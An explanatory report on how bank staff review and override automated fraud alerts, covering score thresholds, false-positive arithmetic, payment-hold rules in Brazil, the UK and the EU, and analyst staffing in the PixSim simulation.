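# How bank staff question and override automated alerts and forecasts

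## What a bank's automated alerts do, and what it means to contest one

Banks use statistical models to screen payments for fraud and to forecast quantities such as the cash they will need next week or the loans that customers will fail to repay. A fraud analyst reads a warning about a transfer and decides whether to let the money leave. A cash planner looks at the forecast for tomorrow's withdrawals and thinks it is too low. Both are operators, meaning employees who review an automated output and may change it. How they can do this while the bank's other payments and plans continue depends as much on staffing and authority as on software.

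### From a score to an alert

When a customer sends a payment, a model computes a fraud score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the payment is fraudulent. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in workshops held by European supervisors mainly used decision-tree models and neural networks to detect fraud.

*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-bank process in which a model's score passes into a set of rules. Some rules concern the business consequences of stopping a payment, while others concern fraud and use the score as one input. The process may then produce an alert, a signal that a payment or account looks suspicious and needs a decision. An operator who disagrees with an alert may therefore be disagreeing with a rule that a colleague wrote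 by hand, and the model may have had little to do with it.

The simplest way to turn scores into actions uses two thresholds. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives each payment a score $S$ between 0 and 1 and sets a lower threshold $\lambda_L$ and an upper one $\lambda_H$. The system approves the payment when $S \le \lambda_L$, sends it to a person when $\lambda_L < S < \lambda_H$ (the review band), and blocks it when $S \ge \lambda_H$. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a card-fraud operation where analysts reviewed transactions with scores from 500 to 617, while the system automatically approved those with very low scores and refused those with very high ones. Analysts also reviewed another 6.2% of the transactions in the data, which had scores outside the band, because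 of rules specific to one client.

The system can err by approving a fraudulent payment or by blocking a legitimate one, which is a false positive. Deng measures the first error as the share of approved payments that are fraudulent and the second as the share of blocked payments that are legitimate, and has the bank set a separate limit for each. Lowering the upper threshold blocks more fraud but also more legitimate payments. Raising the lower threshold saves operators' time but lets more fraud through. The model alone does not determine where to set either threshold.

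Deng also separates confidence in a score from authority to act on it. A model may rank payments well even though the bank lacks the evidence to let it approve or block them alone. The bank learns true outcomes late, through investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks (reversals of card payments), and its own decisions affect which outcomes it learns. On this view, the bank should automate decisions only for score ranges where recent evidence supports doing so, and operators should handle the rest.

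A high score need not end in an automatic block at all. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes four bands, with illustrative cut-offs:

| Score | What staff do | Alerts per 10,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Passive monitoring only | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | Quick check of the account's history and counterparties | about 20 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | Open a case, with closer checks and a search for linked accounts | about 3 |
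| 0.95 and above | Fast-track escalation | about 0.5 |

Escalating a case means passing it to a more senior reviewer instead of deciding it. In this scheme, that reviewer decides whether to file a report of suspicious activity, subject to legal procedures. So the most suspicious cases get the most human attention, whereas in the card-fraud operation they got none.

### What operators may do

An operator reviewing an alert can release the payment, refuse it, escalate it, or ask the customer about it. These cases tend to be hard because the clear ones usually don't reach a person. In the retail-bank process, fraud specialists search internal and external data and may contact the account's owner to ask about the transaction. Some systems first send the customer an automatic query, and if the customer doesn't reply, that alert and the ones after it go to the specialists. Asking takes time, and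 the payment stays on hold in the meantime, though other payments still go through.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system flags 80 of the fraudulent payments. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 legitimate payments, or about 1,000.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
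| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About 7% of the day's 1,080 alerts are for actual fraud. The system wrongly flags only one legitimate payment in a thousand, but legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 10,000 to one, so most alerts are false and deserve to be overturned. If the bank blocked every flagged payment automatically, about 93% of the blocks would hit honest customers. Among payments that pass without an alert, only one in 50,000 is a fraud by Deng's measures.

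Most alerts would still be false alarms if a better model halved the bank's false-positive rate to 0.05%. There would be 580 alerts, of which 14% would be fraud. For half of the alerts to be fraud, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, about a twelfth of its original level.

Given the same numbers, accuracy is a poor measure of an operator's value, because someone who released all 1,080 payments without reviewing them would be right 93% of the time but would let through every fraud the system had caught.

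Operators also make the opposite mistake and refuse payments that they should release. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant-payment fraud, a bank that combined human review with an automatic block for some scores refused about 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days. The automatic rule blocked 43 of them, and analysts refused the other 361. These proportions depend on how accurate the simulation assumes analysts to be, so they do not measure how real staff perform. But they show that sending doubtful payments to people can leave most of the false positives in place, with people making the wrong decisions instead of a rule.

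### Contesting, recourse and override

A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs and have them reconsidered and changed. Researchers disagree about which people this should include. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) draw on Almada (2019), Lyons and colleagues (2021) and Alfrink and colleagues (2023) to include human operators, the people a decision concerns, and third parties. These people can challenge a system by controlling its input data, asking for a decision to be revised, or auditing the system.

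In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use a narrower definition, limiting contestability to cases where an affected individual wants a particular decision reversed. They set aside challenges to how a system is built, a strand in which they place Hirsch and colleagues (2017). Read strictly, their definition excludes an analyst who releases a customer's payment, because the decision was not about the analyst. The wide definition suits a bank better because the operator is often the first person who can object. But the narrow definition is more exact, and most of the account built on it applies equally well to operators.

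Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions about the same case, here a bank payment. Let $y$ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The normatively correct decision matches $y$, so the bank blocks the payment if it is fraudulent and allows it if it is honest. The bank does not know $y$ in advance, so it picks a threshold $\tau$ that sets how much risk of error it will accept. The epistemically correct decision is to block the payment when $p(x)$, the true probability of fraud given the payment's features, exceeds $\tau$. The actual decision uses a model's estimate of that probability and recorded features that may contain mistakes. A decision is normatively contestable when it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable when it differs from the epistemically correct one.

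A block can be epistemically correct and still normatively contestable. Suppose that 40% of payments with a certain pattern are fraudulent, that the bank blocks any payment with a fraud risk above 30%, and that an honest customer makes a payment with this pattern. The block is epistemically correct, because the bank applied its chosen threshold to accurate data, but it is wrong about this customer, and an operator could be right to release the payment. If the imaginary bank refused all of its 1,000 false positives, every refusal would be normatively contestable, but only some would involve an error in the data or the model.

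What evidence should change the bank's mind? Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds:

- Incorrect feature values, where correcting a fact would change the decision. The bank's data might list a customer's old phone as a new device.
- Predictive multiplicity, where other models with equally good support give conflicting predictions for the same case.
- Neglected overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that settle the matter, such as a genuine invoice.

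The first two can show that a decision is epistemically wrong, and the third can show that it is wrong about the actual payment. The third is the stronger ground, and it is usually what an operator wants when telephoning a customer. They doubt that common explanation methods supply grounds this strong, since these methods reveal at most an error somewhere among similar cases.

A person who seeks recourse, by contrast, accepts that the decision was right and wants to change the situation that led to it. The standard example is a rejected borrower who pays off other debts and applies again. In payments, a bank might refuse a customer's transfer to a supplier because it has listed the receiving account as controlled by fraudsters. If the customer gets the supplier's real account details and pays there, that is recourse, and the original refusal stands. If the customer instead shows that the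 bank listed an innocent supplier's account by mistake, that is contestation, and the bank learns of an error that would otherwise stop other people's payments too.

An override is an operator's decision that replaces the automated one. The common phrase "human in the loop" is broader and can mean only that a person is involved somewhere in the process. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), records what 13 banks told the ECB and national supervisors. All the banks said they kept some human involvement in fraud detection, which ranged from making the final decision to oversight after the event, for instance when a client complained. In credit scoring, the phrase sometimes meant only that an employee explained a decision to a customer who asked, and that employee might have no way to change it.

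### How far banks automate

Official surveys give a partial picture. Ten of the ECB's 13 banks used AI models to detect fraud and alert expert investigators in real time. Those ten made up about a quarter of the large banks under ECB supervision that reported using such systems, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covered 352 financial firms, as well as AI vendors and regulators, and found that 57% of the firms had AI fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond. Sixty percent of traditional institutions named the loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

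The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives the most recent British figures, from the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the regulators caution that the two groups of firms differ. A more detailed questionnaire, which 105 firms completed, asked about AI agents, software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Of these firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that acted within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that started and completed actions with little human involvement at the time. For sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% expected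 to use agents within the coming year.

Machines may still block many payments by themselves, since a fraud model with an upper threshold can refuse a transfer without being an agent in any meaningful sense. The previous survey, in 2024, asked about AI systems in general and got a much higher number. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and that firms described 24% of those as semi-autonomous. Both surveys also cover insurers and investment firms, and these figures count firms and systems, not payments. The share of blocked payments that a person sees before the customer does is unknown.

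### What an override requires

On a day with 1,080 alerts, an operator's power to override is useful only if five conditions hold. Meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, a phone call to the customer may produce the best evidence but take the most time, and a careful written record also takes time.

1. Time to decide. The operator needs to reach a decision before the deadline for the payment. Otherwise the default outcome applies, which is whatever the bank has arranged to happen to a held payment when nobody decides.
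2. Usable grounds. A high score tells the operator that the payment resembles past frauds. To overturn the alert with good reason, the operator needs evidence about this payment, such as a wrong entry in the data or a fact that the model never received.
3. Authority to change the outcome. An analyst who can only add a comment, or who must escalate every release, does not have it.
4. A record of what the system produced, what the operator decided, and why. Without one, the bank cannot tell a considered release from a careless one, and has little to offer a customer who later disputes a refusal.
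5. An effect on later decisions. None of the 13 banks in the European workshops let its models go on learning by themselves after deployment, so releasing a payment today does nothing to tomorrow's scores until somebody changes the model, the data or the rules. Singh and colleagues did find reviewers feeding their findings back. In the British survey, however, 94% of the firms that answered in detail had firmwide AI policies or standards, while only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Where nobody does that work, a customer whose rent payment looks odd to the model can expect the same alert next month.

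## How long a payment can wait for a human decision

An operator can stop a fraudulent payment only before the money leaves the bank. Holding a payment gives the operator time to decide without stopping any other payment, but the hold has to end, and the bank then applies the default outcome to any payment that nobody has decided on.

The imaginary bank gets 1,080 alerts a day, 80 of them for actual frauds. Suppose its operators review only half the alerts before the deadline, leaving 40 frauds and 500 honest payments undecided. If the bank pays by default, the 40 frauds go through and the victims lose their money unless somebody refunds them. If it refuses by default, those frauds fail, but so do the 500 honest payments, and the customers who sent them are left with unpaid bills. A longer deadline would leave fewer payments undecided but make honest customers wait longer.

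### Brazil: 30 minutes by day, 60 at night

Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank, carried about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025, worth R$414 on average. According to *PixSim*, a paying bank that suspects an outgoing transfer has 30 minutes during the day, or 60 at night, to decide whether to send it. If nobody decides in time, the transfer settles.

Those minutes matter because the paying bank cannot reverse a payment once it settles. The victim's only recourse within the system is a recovery mechanism. The victim's bank reports the fraud to the receiving bank, which blocks whatever is left in the account and returns it after analysing the case. Customers have 80 days to contest a transfer, but fraudsters rarely leave the money there that long. In 2025 the mechanism returned 8.96% of the value of the claims that banks accepted. Another 52.3% was not returned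 because the account was empty, and 29.8% was still missing after partial returns.

In a case from the central bank's training material, five victims paid into four accounts belonging to mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. The mules forwarded the money within two to four minutes to a single hub account, and from there it went to about 20 others. In under five hours, R$863,000 passed through four steps. Banks take one to three minutes just to notify each other of a fraud, so blocking the first account catches only what the mule has not yet moved.

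The 9% figure covers only accepted claims. Customers contested 0.030% of transfers, and banks accepted claims on 0.0056%, fewer than one in five of those contested. Some rejected claims presumably did not involve fraud, and some frauds never led to a claim.

Recovery may have improved since. Under the 2026 rules, the receiving bank blocks the money as soon as the sending bank registers the fraud. Previously it could analyse the case first, often for hours. Since May 2026 the block also extends to accounts that received money from the first one. When *PixSim* appeared, the central bank's figures ran only to April, so they do not show whether tracing the money this way works.

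The receiving bank has much more time than the paying bank. It may block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours, long enough for a person to investigate properly. Meanwhile, the payee, who may be an honest shopkeeper, has to wait for the money.

Paying by default protects honest customers from a bank's staffing problems. Even if nobody looks at the alert, a rent payment arrives at most an hour late. But fraud victims lose money when nobody reaches their cases in time, and their number depends heavily on how many analysts are on duty.

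### United Kingdom: up to four business days

British banks can hold a payment for days. The government gave them this power to tackle authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. This fraud is hard to catch because the real customer makes the payment and can pass every identity check.

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, allows a bank to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must have those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police or the receiving bank, and find out whether to go ahead. It must end by the close of the fourth business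 day after the bank receives the order.

If an order arrives on a Monday, the bank needs its grounds for a delay by the end of Tuesday and must finish by the end of Friday. For a Thursday order, the deadlines are Friday and the following Wednesday, so the customer may wait six days. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, but not card payments that the merchant initiates. Larger business customers can agree with their bank that the power will not apply to them.

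A month later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Under this guidance, a bank has reasonable grounds only if it has a factual basis that goes beyond speculation, though this may fall short of knowledge. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because even customers with steady habits sometimes do something new, so unusualness justifies only further enquiry.

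A model may give a high risk score to a large first payment to a new payee late at night, but the customer could be paying a builder. The FCA expects banks to consider what their technology finds together with the circumstances of the particular payment. In practice, an operator needs evidence about that payment to keep holding it, as well as to release it.

The draft guidance included a list of risk factors and types of fraud. Many of the firms that commented said the list would soon be out of date and would lead banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep it to protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed it, which gives banks more room for judgment but leaves customers with less to cite when they think a bank has judged badly.

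The FCA also bars banks from using the four days as a routine waiting period. Once a bank has established that it should pay, it must pay. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious at the end of the fourth day but had no new information. The FCA answered only that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment, and that the bank must give notice of a refusal by the end of that day. Unlike in Brazil, there is no automatic outcome, so someone at the bank must pay or refuse. If nobody does, the payment is late, because the bank has no permission to delay it further.

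By the end of the business day after receipt, the bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from the payer. The FCA wants this notice to include enough detail for the customer to understand the risk, even if the bank has no questions to ask. The bank should not notify the payer if it comes to suspect them of complicity, or if doing so would be unlawful, for example by tipping off someone under investigation. The FCA also thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach by phone or in a branch. This contact gives an honest customer a chance to produce the invoice that the model did not have. A deceived customer may instead repeat the fraudster's story, which is one reason the call takes skill.

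The bank is liable for charges and interest that the customer incurs because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through. If a credit card payment that the bank delayed arrives late, the bank covers the card company's late fee and interest. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as the profit on an investment that the customer could not make in time. During the delay, the money stays in the account and earns any interest due, but the customer cannot spend it.

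These costs are small compared with the cost of releasing a fraudulent payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud (FCA, 2024). A bank that releases a fraudulent £5,000 payment may have to refund most or all of the money, while a bank that delays an honest payment of the same size may owe only a late fee and a little interest. The Electronic Money Association (EMA, 2023), a trade body, had asked the Treasury to make the delay optional, so that a bank that paid promptly would not be at fault merely because it could have waited. The delay is optional, but the reimbursement rule gives banks a strong financial reason to use it.

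### European Union: ten seconds for an instant transfer

EU banks have ten seconds to complete an instant credit transfer in euros, which is too short for an operator to read an alert, let alone telephone the customer. The review band between the two thresholds is therefore useless during the payment, and in practice the bank has to choose a single threshold above which its system refuses the transfer. For ordinary transfers, the receiving bank must have the money by the end of the next business day, which leaves some time for a person to review an alert.

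A new Payment Services Regulation covers both kinds of suspicious payment, but as of early December 2026 it is not yet law. The member states adopted it in the Council on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains that the Regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and that most of it applies 21 months after that. Banks will therefore probably not have to follow it before late 2028.

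The final compromise text, published by the Council of the EU (2026) in April, requires the payer's bank to monitor each payment for fraud before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before making the money available. If the payer's bank cannot show the payer that both banks did this, it must refund the payment.

The payer's bank must suspend a payment when monitoring or other information gives it objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, whereas a British bank may choose to suspend it. As in Britain, a payment is not suspicious just because it is unusual. A mismatch between the payee's name and account number is not enough by itself either.

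For an ordinary transfer, the bank must then promptly tell the payer what information it needs and explain the risk it has identified. It must make all reasonable efforts to reach the payer, and the payer must be able to contact the bank at any time. The bank has to decide whether to pay by the end of the next business day. If the payer hasn't replied by then, the bank decides on the evidence it has rather than automatically paying or refusing.

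The rules put suspension before a further assessment because some member states wanted a better fit with EU data-protection law. In a negotiating paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed that monitoring should lead only to a suspension, with more checks before the final decision.

Instant transfers get almost none of this. The bank can decide without contacting the payer, relying on monitoring and whatever else it already knows. If it refuses, it must notify the payer within ten seconds of receiving the order, with specific reasons and, where applicable, a way to have the decision corrected. The customer could then resubmit the payment as an ordinary transfer, which would give an operator until the next business day to review it.

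Because there is so little time, the evidence has to be ready before the payment starts. The Regulation requires banks to share data with each other when they have justified reasons to suspect a user of fraud. Pix already has a similar arrangement. Before each transfer, the paying bank can see the age and type of the receiving account, its recent payments, and any fraud markers that other banks have added. This data can improve the automatic decision, but it can't include the fact that only the customer knows.

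The payee's bank may also withhold a payment and send it back if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and it must do so if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". During the negotiations, according to another Council of the EU paper, member states broadly supported letting this bank freeze the money, though some doubted that two days would be enough. The final Regulation includes no such freezing period, nor any equivalent of Brazil's 72 hours. The bank has to decide before it makes the money available, which it must normally do immediately, and for an instant transfer it must announce any return within the same ten seconds. Money-laundering law may still require it to stop a transaction.

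If the payer's bank had good reason to suspect a payment but let it through, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. The bank must prove that it followed the rules. An alert may therefore be used as evidence against the bank, so an operator who releases the payment has good reason to record what removed the suspicion. If the bank had no good reason for suspicion, a customer tricked into paying may still bear the loss. The main exception is that consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank get a refund, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

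Honest customers get less protection. The bank may not charge a fee for refusing a payment it suspects is fraudulent, and it must cover the charges and interest a customer incurs when it executes a payment late or not at all. But under that liability rule, a refused order counts as never received. As the text stands, if the bank refuses an honest payment on time, the customer seems to have no claim under this rule for the resulting late fee, whereas a British bank that had delayed the payment would owe it.

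### The rules side by side

The two EU columns describe the new Regulation, which does not apply yet.

| | Brazil (Pix) | United Kingdom | EU, ordinary transfer | EU, instant transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The paying bank suspects the transfer | Reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud | Same as for ordinary transfers |
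| Maximum wait | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | End of the fourth business day after receipt | End of the next business day | Ten seconds |
| Default outcome | The payment settles | None; the bank must pay or refuse | None; the bank must decide even if the payer does not reply | None; in practice, software decides |
| Notice to the payer | *PixSim* describes none | Delay and reasons, by the end of the next business day | Information needed and risks, without undue delay | Refusal only, within ten seconds |
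| Liability | The victim recovers what is left in the receiving accounts | The bank pays charges and interest for the delay, and reimburses most fraud victims | The payer bears no loss if the bank had grounds to suspend the payment and did not | Same as for ordinary transfers |

### Are holds worth the harm they do?

Most people whose payments a bank holds have probably done nothing wrong, as with 1,000 of the 1,080 at the imaginary bank. A half-hour wait is usually a nuisance, but someone who waits several days can lose a flat or a business deal, and under the British rules the customer bears that loss.

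Firms that offer open banking, which lets customers pay from their bank account through another company's app, raised a more specific problem with the FCA. A customer authorises a payment to a shop and thinks it has gone through, but the bank delays it. The shop receives nothing, assumes the customer has cancelled, and keeps the goods. Days later the money arrives. The app's provider can't cancel the payment in the meantime, and the bank doesn't have to tell the provider about the delay. Some firms asked the FCA to exempt these payments. The FCA said its guidance could not do that, but it expects banks to treat them like any other payments unless they have objective, documented reasons not to.

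The case for holds is that a delay usually does less damage than a fraud, which may be impossible to reverse. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Let $p$ be the share of held payments that are fraudulent and $q$ the share of those frauds that operators catch. Let $L$ be the loss from a fraud that gets through and $h$ the average harm to an honest customer from waiting. Leaving aside staff costs and honest payments that operators wrongly refuse, holding payments does more good than harm when

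$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,h.$$

In Brazil, the average accepted claim was R$1,975, and about 91% of the value of such claims went unrecovered, so $L$ is about R$1,800. With the imaginary bank's mix of 80 frauds to 1,000 honest payments, and operators who catch every fraud, holds are worthwhile if waiting costs an honest customer less than about R$144. If operators catch half, the limit is R$72. A half-hour wait seldom costs that much, but a four-day wait easily could. These limits combine an invented bank with Brazilian averages, so they can't be used to set the limit for a real bank. Still, a bank should probably have stronger evidence, or more money at stake, before it makes someone wait for days. The British rules partly reflect this, since a bank needs reasonable grounds before it can use the longer delay.

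A hold may also work better than an immediate refusal. Firms told the FCA that customers who trust a fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. A delay gives staff time to talk them out of the payment, and the FCA confirmed that the rules allow such a delay.

Spending limits can give people more time to act without stopping a particular payment. Pix caps transfers from individuals' accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the customer has raised the cap. Under the EU Regulation, as The Portugal Brief explains, a limit increase made by phone or app takes effect after four hours by default. A fraudster who persuades a customer to raise the limit therefore can't empty the account straight away, and payments below the old limit go through as before.

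No public figures appear to show how often banks use holds, or how many held payments turn out to be honest. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the payment's value and outcome, and whether they had identified the customer as vulnerable. Some firms wanted compulsory reporting, and a few suggested that the FCA collect counts of correct and mistaken delays. The FCA decided to gather data through its normal supervision first and consult on a permanent system later. Brazil's central bank publishes monthly figures on recovery claims, but *PixSim* notes that no public figure shows how much fraud banks prevent by screening outgoing payments. The new EU Regulation will require banks to report fraud statistics at least once a year, including refunds granted and refused, but it does not expressly require them to count the honest payments they suspended.

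## Which alerts reach a person when staff are limited

If an alert expires in the queue before an analyst reviews it, the default outcome applies to the customer and nobody has the chance to override it. To prevent this, a bank can hire more analysts, but it can also change when they work, which alerts they receive and the order in which they review them.

### How many people 1,080 alerts need

The imaginary bank gets 1,080 alerts a day. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 108 hours. Suppose each analyst spends 80% of an eight-hour shift, or 6.4 hours, on reviews, which leaves time for breaks and slack for when several alerts arrive together. The bank then needs about 17 analyst shifts a day.

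*PixSim* assumes the six-minute figure because its designers found no public source for one. The figure is a median, and a few long cases raise the simulation's average to about 7.2 minutes. At that average, the bank would need 20 shifts. If one alert in ten takes another 20 minutes because the analyst has to phone the customer, the six-minute estimate of total work grows by 36 hours, or a third. The rest of this example uses six minutes.

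Alerts don't arrive evenly, because people make more payments by day than at night. Suppose the bank's day looks like this:

| Eight-hour period | Alerts per hour | Alerts in the period | Analysts needed at about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 90 | 720 | 11 |
| Evening | 30 | 240 | 4 |
| Night | 15 | 120 | 2 |

The total is still 17 shifts, provided that 11 of them fall in the daytime. Suppose the bank instead keeps six people on duty around the clock, which takes 18 shifts. Working without a pause, they finish 60 alerts an hour, but 90 arrive each hour in the daytime, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After the first hour, the queue holds half an hour's work. Because alerts expire after 30 minutes, at least a third of new ones then expire for as long as the peak lasts, or at least 210 by the end of the day. If fraud is as common among these as among the other alerts, about 16 of the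 80 frauds expire before anyone reviews them. At night, the same six people have enough work for a quarter of their time.

If the bank has only 30 minutes to decide on an alert, it has to staff for its busiest hour. With an even rota, that would take 11 people at all hours, or 33 shifts. A longer hold would save most of that money. If the deadline were the end of the next business day, the bank could staff for its average hour, and six people around the clock could review every alert. The backlog would reach 240 alerts at the end of the daytime period, and the longest wait would be four hours, but the team would catch up during the evening.

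### Fixed thresholds

According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, banks usually set a fixed alert threshold from historical data when they build or retrain the scoring model, which may happen only every few years. When there are more alerts than the team can process, staff drop the excess or put it in a backlog. In busy periods, the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of the team's capacity. Nobody investigates them, so any fraud among them appears as a legitimate payment in the bank's data unless the customer reports it.

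A higher threshold would prevent the overflow, but in quiet periods analysts would sit idle while frauds scoring just below it went through. No single threshold works for long either. The same paper compared 11 thresholds on card transactions from 2016, using scores from 1 to 99. The best threshold was 63 in March and April, 61 or 62 over the next four months, and 60 in September.

A fixed threshold also ignores how much a review could save. Lykouris and Weng (2024) make this point about social media posts in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, but it also applies to payments. If a bank approves a £50 payment with a 50% chance of fraud, its expected loss is £25, compared with £2,000 for a £20,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud. A review band based only on the fraud score could send the small payment to an analyst and approve the large one automatically.

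### Thresholds that follow the workload

A bank can instead raise the threshold when analysts are busy and lower it when they have time. The 2020 paper trained a program by trial and error to pick one of the 11 thresholds every hour. Its choice depended on the hour, the current threshold, the value of the fraud caught and missed, and how many of the day's 500 allowed alerts the bank had used. The program learned to set high thresholds early in the day, lower them during business hours, and raise them again in the evening to stay within the limit.

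From October to December, the program saved a net $334,158, counted as the fraud it stopped minus the fraud it missed. The best fixed threshold saved $317,247, about 5% less. A real bank would probably gain more than this by switching to the program, since it could not have known in advance which fixed threshold would be best. But the measure doesn't count false positives, so only the daily limit restrained the program from flagging honest customers.

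The best rule has a simple form if reviewers never make mistakes, as Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove. Let $c$ be the cost of a wrong automatic decision and $h$ the probability that the automatic decision is right. Let $M(b)$ be the cost of adding a case to a queue that already holds $b$ cases, including both the reviewer's time and the delay to later cases. The system should send the case to a person when

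$$c\,(1-h) > M(b).$$

Suppose a wrong decision costs £100. When the queue is short and adding a case costs £10, a person should see every case in which the machine is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises that cost to £40, the threshold falls to 60%. Saketos and colleagues tested a learning version of this rule on mathematical and medical questions that a language model answered. Taking account of the queue made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next one arrived, but made a large difference when they fell behind.

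With a moving threshold, the bank can immediately send an honest payment that it isn't going to review, instead of making the customer wait half an hour in an overflowing queue. But two identical payments can be treated differently at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., so an operator who later has to explain why nobody reviewed a fraudulent payment will need to know what the threshold was at the time.

### What happened in PixSim

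*PixSim*, released in September 2026, compares fixed rules with rules that take the analysts' queue into account, under Brazil's deadlines for reviewing transfers. It simulates 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million transfers a month, along with fraudsters and their money mules. A model scores each transfer, and a rule decides how to handle it. Analysts review alerts in order of arrival, and if they miss a transfer's deadline, it settles.

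The main comparison involves four rules:

- Pass everything, which serves as the baseline.
- Send transfers above a fixed score to analysts, up to an hourly limit.
- Send transfers above a fixed score to analysts, and automatically refuse those above a higher score.
- Send transfers above a score that rises as the queue grows, with no automatic refusals.

When the simulated banks passed everything, victims lost about 78% of the money that fraudsters took, even after the recovery mechanism had done its work. With six analysts and the hourly limit, they lost 41%. The other two rules did better:

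| | Six analysts, matched to arrivals | The same hours, spread evenly | Three analysts, matched to arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed threshold with automatic refusals** | | | |
| Alerts that expired | 2% | 52% | 77% |
| Fraud value stopped at the victim's payment | 57% | 36% | 24% |
| Fraud value lost in the end | 12% | 27% | 32% |
| **Queue-aware threshold** | | | |
| Alerts that expired | 1% | 3% | 12% |
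| Fraud value stopped at the victim's payment | 52% | 45% | 40% |
| Fraud value lost in the end | 22% | 27% | 31% |

Under the fixed rule, scheduling shifts to match when alerts arrived cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%, with no extra staff hours and no change to the model.

With six analysts, the fixed rule lost less money than the queue-aware rule because it refused the most suspicious transfers without using any of the analysts' time. Halving the team removed that advantage, and the fixed rule's results worsened relative to the queue-aware rule's in all 20 pairs of simulated worlds. Early runs suggested that the queue-aware rule was better with four analysts, but ten new runs with a test chosen in advance did not confirm this. *PixSim* did not test automatic refusals combined with a queue-aware threshold, so part of the difference between the two rules may come from the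 refusals.

Final losses also make the fixed rule look better than it would be for a single bank acting alone. In the simulation, every bank uses the same rule, so a fraud that gets past the victim's bank may still fail when a mule tries to pass the money on. With three analysts, the fixed rule stopped 24% of fraud value at the victim's payment and kept another 27% from moving on later. A bank acting alone can count only on what it stops at the victim's payment, and the queue-aware rule stopped much more there when staff were short.

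Under the fixed rule, 2% of alerts expired with six analysts, 19% with five and 59% with four, so one sick colleague could leave the team unable to override many alerts. A surge in fraud did similar damage. When the simulation had five times as much fraud but the same six analysts and settings, every rule stopped only 9% to 16% of the fraud value before settlement.

Under the fixed rule, the number of legitimate transfers refused over 20 days fell from 404 to 127 when the team shrank from six people to three. Analysts saw fewer alerts, so they had fewer chances to refuse a legitimate transfer by mistake, and undecided payments went through by default. If the rule had refused undecided payments instead, the same staff shortage would have increased the number of legitimate transfers refused.

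All these results depend on assumptions about the analysts. In the simulation, analysts refuse 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which the victim makes the payment, and they wrongly refuse 3% of honest transfers. No public data supports these numbers or the assumed review time. If real reviews took half as long, three analysts could do the work of six. The effect of matching shifts to arrivals seems the safest result to apply elsewhere, because it also follows from simple arithmetic.

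The results also depend on the quality of the scores, which is often measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. When noise reduced the model's AUC from 0.94 to 0.87, so many payments scored close to the maximum that the queue-aware rule could no longer raise its threshold above them, and 99% of its alerts expired. At an AUC of 0.70, the fixed rule automatically refused about 423,000 honest transfers. *PixSim* has no public figure for the quality of real banks' scores.

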